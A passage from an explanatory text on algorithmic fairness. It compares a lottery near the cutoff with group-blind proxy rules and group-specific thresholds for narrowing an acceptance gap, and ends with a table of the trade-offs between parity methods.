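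However, a lottery is an inefficient way to reach parity. Suppose the employer in the hair-length example rejects ten of the 0.6 scorers at random and accepts ten of the 0.4 scorers at random. It can expect four fewer correct decisions, and the gap narrows by four points. For the same loss, the best group-blind rule using hair with an 80% match narrows the gap by 14 points, and group-specific thresholds eliminate the full 20-point gap. On average, four qualified members of B lose places in the lottery, compared with 1.4 under the rule that uses hair and none under the thresholds. The lottery's results don't depend on how strongly hair encodes the group, because it ignores hair.

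The final table compares the options when encoding is partial. Accuracy means agreement with the recorded outcomes, assuming well-estimated models.

| Option | Impact parity | Within-group ordering | Accuracy | Attribute needed at decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-specific thresholds | yes | kept | highest for the chosen acceptance rates | yes |
| Parity-seeking DLP | approximately, if well built | usually broken | lower than thresholds at the same rates | no |
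| Deleting the attribute | no | can break | highest without the attribute | no |
| Averaging the attribute out | no | kept where both groups rank features alike | no higher than deletion | no |
| Separate models, one cutoff | no | kept | highest overall | yes |
| Removing or weakening proxies | no | not guaranteed | often falls when useful features go | no |
| Group-blind rule that takes no places away | only with extra places | can be kept | falls more when proxies are weak | no |
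| Lottery near the cutoff | gap narrows slightly | kept in chances, not in results | large loss per point of gap closed | no |
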